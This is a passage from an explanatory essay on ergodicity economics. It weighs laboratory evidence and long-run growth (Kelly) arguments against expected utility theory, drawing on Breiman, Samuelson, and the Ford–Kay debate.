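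Money outside the laboratory creates a problem for both theories. Skjold and colleagues calculated γ from points in the game and left out the participants' savings. Someone with 50,000 kroner in the bank has little reason to be cautious about a payment of around 500. If their utility were logarithmic in total wealth and their pay proportional to points, they would show a γ of roughly 0.01 in both sessions. Neither EUT nor the claim that people maximise the growth of all their wealth then explains the multiplicative estimate of 1.06.

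Collins infers that participants treated the game as separate from their other finances, a habit known as narrow bracketing. Narrow bracketing is common in laboratory studies of risk, but it is a psychological assumption, and Peters has presented EE as a way to do without such assumptions. Collins adds that participants can invest their winnings afterwards, so if wealth grows multiplicatively outside the game, the best choice within an additive game may not be best for their total wealth. Meder and colleagues had made their claim only about wealth in the game.

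### What the results mean for Toda's charge

Skjold and colleagues acknowledge that their "EUT model" is "a specific interpretation" of EUT. The model gives each person one stable utility function over the points on the screen. The Bayes factor of about 10¹²¹ decisively favours EE over this model, but it doesn't apply to versions of EUT that use final payments or total wealth.

According to Doctor and colleagues, even a clean refutation of EUT would not have been new, because economists have known of counterexamples since Maurice Allais's work. Many now prefer prospect theory, in which people weigh gains and losses separately and distort probabilities. Meder and colleagues tested a version of prospect theory against EE, and EE did much better. But they left out the distortion of probabilities on the grounds that every chance was fifty-fifty. Doctor and colleagues object that the distortion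 can still affect choices between even chances. An even chance of 90 or 10 has the same average as an even chance of 60 or 40, yet someone who gives the better outcome a weight below one half will prefer the second gamble, even with linear utility.

The experiments are much clearer on Toda's claim that EE has no falsifiable implications. In Financial Advisor's *Everything We’ve Learned About Modern Economic Theory Is Wrong*, Hulme said of the scanner experiment that EE had "made a very bold, falsifiable prediction" that held. That seems right, because EE predicted two values of γ in advance, when participants' answers could easily have implied other values, and a larger preregistered experiment then found values close to both. Toda's claim is therefore no longer tenable, at least in the laboratory, although these results do not refute EUT, which survives in the versions that the experiments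 did not test.

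## Whether long-run growth is a sound rule for repeated risks

People can maximise growth in a laboratory even if they shouldn't. Peters and Gell-Mann say that they should, because maximising the expected value of a quantity that isn't ergodic "cannot be considered rational for an individual". The best mathematical support for maximising growth predates ergodicity economics by almost fifty years.

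### What Breiman proved

In 1961 the probabilist Leo Breiman, in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, imagined an infinitely wealthy friend who matches any bet on a coin biased towards heads. Staking everything on every toss leads to ruin, as it did for Kelly's gambler, but wealth grows without limit for someone who stakes a small fixed fraction of it each time. The fraction that maximises growth is p − q, where p is the probability of heads and q the probability of tails. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, it is 20%.

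Breiman compared the growth maximiser with every rival in games of this kind, including those who adjust their stakes in response to past results. In each round, a rival's expected gain in log wealth falls short of the maximum by zero or more. If these shortfalls add up to infinity and the rival never goes broke, then with probability one the ratio of the growth maximiser's wealth to the rival's grows without limit. This happens to anyone who sticks to a different fixed fraction, but not to someone who bets differently for a thousand rounds and then copies the growth maximiser.

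Some of Breiman's results also hold for a finite number of rounds. After any number of rounds, the expected ratio of a rival's wealth to the growth maximiser's is at most 1, so the rival has at most a one-in-ten chance of being ten times as rich. Breiman also showed, under a mild technical condition, that a rival can reach a target sum only a limited number of rounds sooner on average, and that this limit does not grow with the target.

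### Choosing the stake

The coin game looked so damaging to expected values partly because the player had to bet everything. Suppose the player can instead stake any fraction f of current wealth on each toss. Heads then multiplies wealth by 1 + 0.5f and tails by 1 − 0.4f, so the typical growth factor per round is

√[(1 + 0.5f)(1 − 0.4f)].

This is largest at f = ¼, where it equals about 1.006. At f = ½ it is exactly 1, and at higher stakes the player's wealth shrinks in the long run.

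An EUT player with relative risk aversion γ stakes

f = (k − 1)/(0.5 + 0.4k), where k = 1.25^(1/γ),

or everything if the formula gives more than 1. The table shows what happens to four such players who start with $100.

| γ | Stake | Typical growth per round | Median after 100 rounds | Mean after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | 0.47% | $159 | $186 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.62% | $186 | $346 |
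| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | $100 | $1,181 |
| below 0.24 | 100% | −5.1% | $0.52 | $13,150 |

So EUT alone doesn't imply taking the ruinous bet. Only players who are risk-neutral or close to it stake everything. A player with γ = 2 stakes half as much as the growth maximiser and still gets three quarters of the growth rate.

Peters has complained that the free choice of a utility function "can be abused to justify reckless behaviour". The complaint is partly fair because, as in the portfolio problem, any player with a γ below ½ is bound to lose money in the long run, and nothing in EUT makes this a mistake. But the same freedom also allows players to be more careful than they would be if they followed EE.

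The distinction matters in reinforcement learning, where software agents learn by trial and error to collect rewards. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents trained with a standard algorithm to maximise expected return in this version of the coin game did better than if they had staked everything, but still lost money. A risk-neutral player maximises expected return, so the result is a reason for caution about that goal, not about expected utility in general.

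### Almost certain to finish ahead

Long before EE, economists accepted results like Breiman's but rejected the advice that seems to follow from them. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (Samuelson, 2011), first published in 1971, Paul Samuelson agreed that a growth maximiser is "virtually certain" to end a long sequence of bets with more wealth, and so with more utility. But he denied that this makes the strategy best, or even approximately best, for any finite number of rounds. For the standard family of utility functions, maximising growth is best only if γ = 1.

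For example, the player with γ = 2 maximises expected utility by minimising the expected value of 1/wealth. At the growth-maximising stake of ¼, each round multiplies 1/wealth by 1/1.125 or 1/0.9. These average exactly 1, so the player's expected utility never changes, and they would be indifferent between playing 10,000 rounds and not playing. At their own stake of ⅛, they value 100 rounds as highly as a guaranteed increase from $100 to $136, and the advantage over the larger stake grows with the number of rounds.

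This counterexample is valid but awkward for EUT. After 10,000 rounds at a stake of ¼, the player has about one chance in 80 million of being behind, and median wealth has grown by a factor of roughly 10²⁷. Runs with around 4,400 heads cancel out this prospect, although their probability is less than one in a billion billion. They leave the player with practically nothing, and when γ is 2, utility falls so steeply near zero wealth that they still count. One can accept Samuelson's logic and still doubt that any sensible person has that utility function all the way down to a fraction of a cent.

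Samuelson also considered utility functions with a ceiling and a floor, where more money eventually adds almost nothing and losing everything is only finitely bad. With such functions, a nearly certain outcome largely determines expected utility, but this barely helps in choosing a stake. In the coin game, the probability of reaching any given level of wealth approaches one as the rounds continue, for any fixed stake between zero and a half, so expected utility approaches its ceiling at 10% as well as at 25%. According to Samuelson, the best strategy in such cases varies the fraction staked, usually taking more risk than the growth maximiser at low wealth and less at high wealth.

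Merton and Samuelson (1974), in *Fallacy of the log-normal approximation*, criticised a related shortcut, which is to treat wealth after many rounds as exactly log-normal and optimise on that basis. The logarithm of wealth does come to resemble a normal distribution over many rounds, but the approximation is good for typical results and poor for extreme ones, and an expected value can depend heavily on the extremes. In the coin game with everything staked, the shortcut gives a mean of about $18,600 after 100 rounds, when the true mean is $13,150. After 1,000 rounds, its answer is 32 times too high. The shortcut causes no error in Toda's portfolio problem, because wealth there is exactly log-normal.

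A defender of growth could give up on expected utility and simply choose whichever option is more likely to leave them richer. Samuelson had already objected to this in *Risk and Uncertainty*, because such choices can go round in a circle. For example, consider three independent prizes:

- Prize A is $300 for certain.
- Prize B is $400 with probability 60%, and otherwise $100.
- Prize C is $500 with probability 40%, and otherwise $200.

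B beats A 60% of the time, C beats B 64% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time, so a rule of choosing whichever option is more likely to come out ahead gives no consistent ranking. Long-run growth rates avoid this problem because each option has a single rate, and the rates can be ranked. The same problem arises if someone justifies using the growth rate over a short series of risks by saying that it will probably leave them ahead.

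In *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (2011), first published in 1979, Samuelson conceded that someone who maximises expected log wealth will, "with odds that go to one as N soars", beat someone who follows Samuelson's own taste for risk. He still preferred his own taste. In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections* (2016), Ziemba defends the Kelly criterion, partly because it maximises median wealth, but accepts that Samuelson's points are correct in theory. He also warns that the criterion can call for extremely large bets when a short-term opportunity looks very good. By Breiman's formula, a coin with a 90% chance of heads justifies staking 80% of one's wealth, which leaves a 10% chance of losing that stake on each toss.

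### When growth picks the certain loss

Doctor and colleagues constructed a case in which choosing by growth rate seems plainly wrong. A person with $10,000 must choose between two processes that each last three rounds. Under the first, every round divides wealth by 1,000, so the person is certain to end with a thousandth of a cent. Under the second, each round has a 0.9999 chance of multiplying wealth by 10 and a 0.0001 chance of multiplying it by 10^(−200,000). This gives the person a 99.97% chance of ending with $10 million and a 0.03% chance of ending with essentially nothing.

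Almost anyone would choose the second process, but maximising long-run growth means choosing the first, which is certain to lose. The first process loses three powers of ten every round. The second gains one in nearly every round, but in a rare disaster it loses 200,000. Those disasters average out to a loss of 20 per round, so the second process has an expected change of about −19 powers of ten per round.

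Logarithmic utility gives the same answer because it uses the same calculation, and any higher γ gives that answer too. The example therefore doesn't favor EUT over EE when the EUT player has a γ of 1 or more, although Doctor and colleagues direct it only at growth rates. Like Samuelson's counterexample, it relies on these utility functions giving enormous weight to the difference between a thousandth of a cent and a vastly smaller sum. A person with logarithmic utility of total wealth who kept a single dollar outside the game would readily choose the second process.

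An economist using EUT can avoid this problem by assuming that the person's utility function has a floor, or that their γ is below 1. An economist using EE can't choose the function, because the dynamics, which are multiplicative here, determine it.

The growth rate goes wrong over a few rounds because its formula doesn't include the number of rounds. The disaster strikes once in 10,000 rounds on average and becomes more likely than not only after about 7,000. The growth rate ranks the second process as worse, which is right for someone who will face that many rounds. The ranking is the same for someone who will face only three, even though they will stop long before the disaster becomes likely.

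### Ford and Kay against eleven authors

The fullest published debate about EE as a theory of choice centres on the same difference between a few rounds and infinitely many. It began in *Econ Journal Watch* in September 2023, when Matthew Ford and John Kay called EE old-fashioned growth optimisation with a new justification. Eleven proponents of EE, including Peters, replied in the same issue, and Ford and Kay answered in March 2024.

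Proponents of ergodicity economics have partly accepted that their theory derives from earlier work. Meder and colleagues write that it can be seen as a generalisation of the Kelly criterion to a larger class of problems. The generalisation has led to successful predictions in the laboratory, but it doesn't make growth a better goal than it was when Kelly published the criterion in 1956.

The two sides also disagree about what Ford and Kay argued. Their paper, *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, describes growth-optimal approaches as "necessarily always incompatible" with EUT. But Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”*, attribute a "claim of equivalence" to Ford and Kay and cite the laboratory results against it. Ford and Kay (2024), in *Rejoinder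 on Ergodicity Economics*, say that the reply misread them and left their criticism unanswered.

Ergodicity economics and expected utility theory can be equivalent in one sense and incompatible in another. The mapping that Peters and Adamou proved makes them equivalent for one wealth process at a time. When the process changes, the two theories differ, so they are incompatible as general accounts of choice. Citing the experiments against equivalence responds to a claim that Ford and Kay, judging by their wording, don't seem to make.

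Hulme and colleagues also read Ford and Kay as saying that EE works only where no measurable uncertainty is left, which would make its results trivial. They replied that uncertainty is large where the model operates. The coin game supports their reply. A growth maximiser who stakes a quarter of their wealth each round has a 31% chance of having less than they started with after 100 rounds, compared with 18% for the player with γ = 2. The growth maximiser has only a 62% chance of being the richer of the two at that point, and needs about 3,500 rounds to raise that chance to 95%.

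However, this doesn't justify using growth as a rule for those 100 rounds. The argument for ranking stakes by their growth rate is that time eventually removes the uncertainty. If plenty of uncertainty remains, the growth rate alone isn't enough to decide whether a faster typical rise is worth a 31% chance of a loss.

Ford makes the related point, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, that anyone who cares only about their final wealth can rewrite a finite series of compounding bets as a single lottery. For example, two tosses of the original coin game, starting with $100, amount to one lottery with a 25% chance of $36, a 50% chance of $90 and a 25% chance of $225. An EUT player makes the same choice under either description, because the final sums and their probabilities are the same.

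Whether someone who maximises long-run growth takes a bet depends on the bets that follow it, as Abramowitz accepts for a single toss. They refuse this lottery as part of a long compounding series but accept it as one of many bets with the same fixed dollar amounts, because it gains $10.25 on average. Peters and his colleagues can reasonably see this as a strength, since a loss does more harm when it also shrinks every later bet. But if the person never gambles again, long-run growth gives no reason either to accept or to refuse the lottery.

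This is also why it is hard to do without preferences. Peters and Adamou present growth optimality as needing little more than a preference for more wealth over less, in situations where time reduces uncertainty. But in a short series, people who all want more wealth can still disagree about how much to stake. Suppose someone must double their money within two tosses of Breiman's 60% coin to repay a debt. Staking 20% each time can raise their wealth by at most 44%, so the growth maximiser is certain to fail. Staking everything on the first toss, and stopping if it wins, succeeds 60% of the time. Breiman found that the best strategies for such deadlines differ from growth maximisation, although he thought growth maximisation approximated them well when many rounds remain.

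Even over a very long series, a person who goes from "almost certainly richer" to "better" must disregard sufficiently unlikely disasters. Many people would happily do that, and after 10,000 rounds of the coin game it seems more sensible than the indifference of the player with γ = 2, but it is still an attitude to risk. To show exactly where EE departs from established models, Lawson asked what axioms a person's preferences must satisfy for that person to maximise time-average growth.
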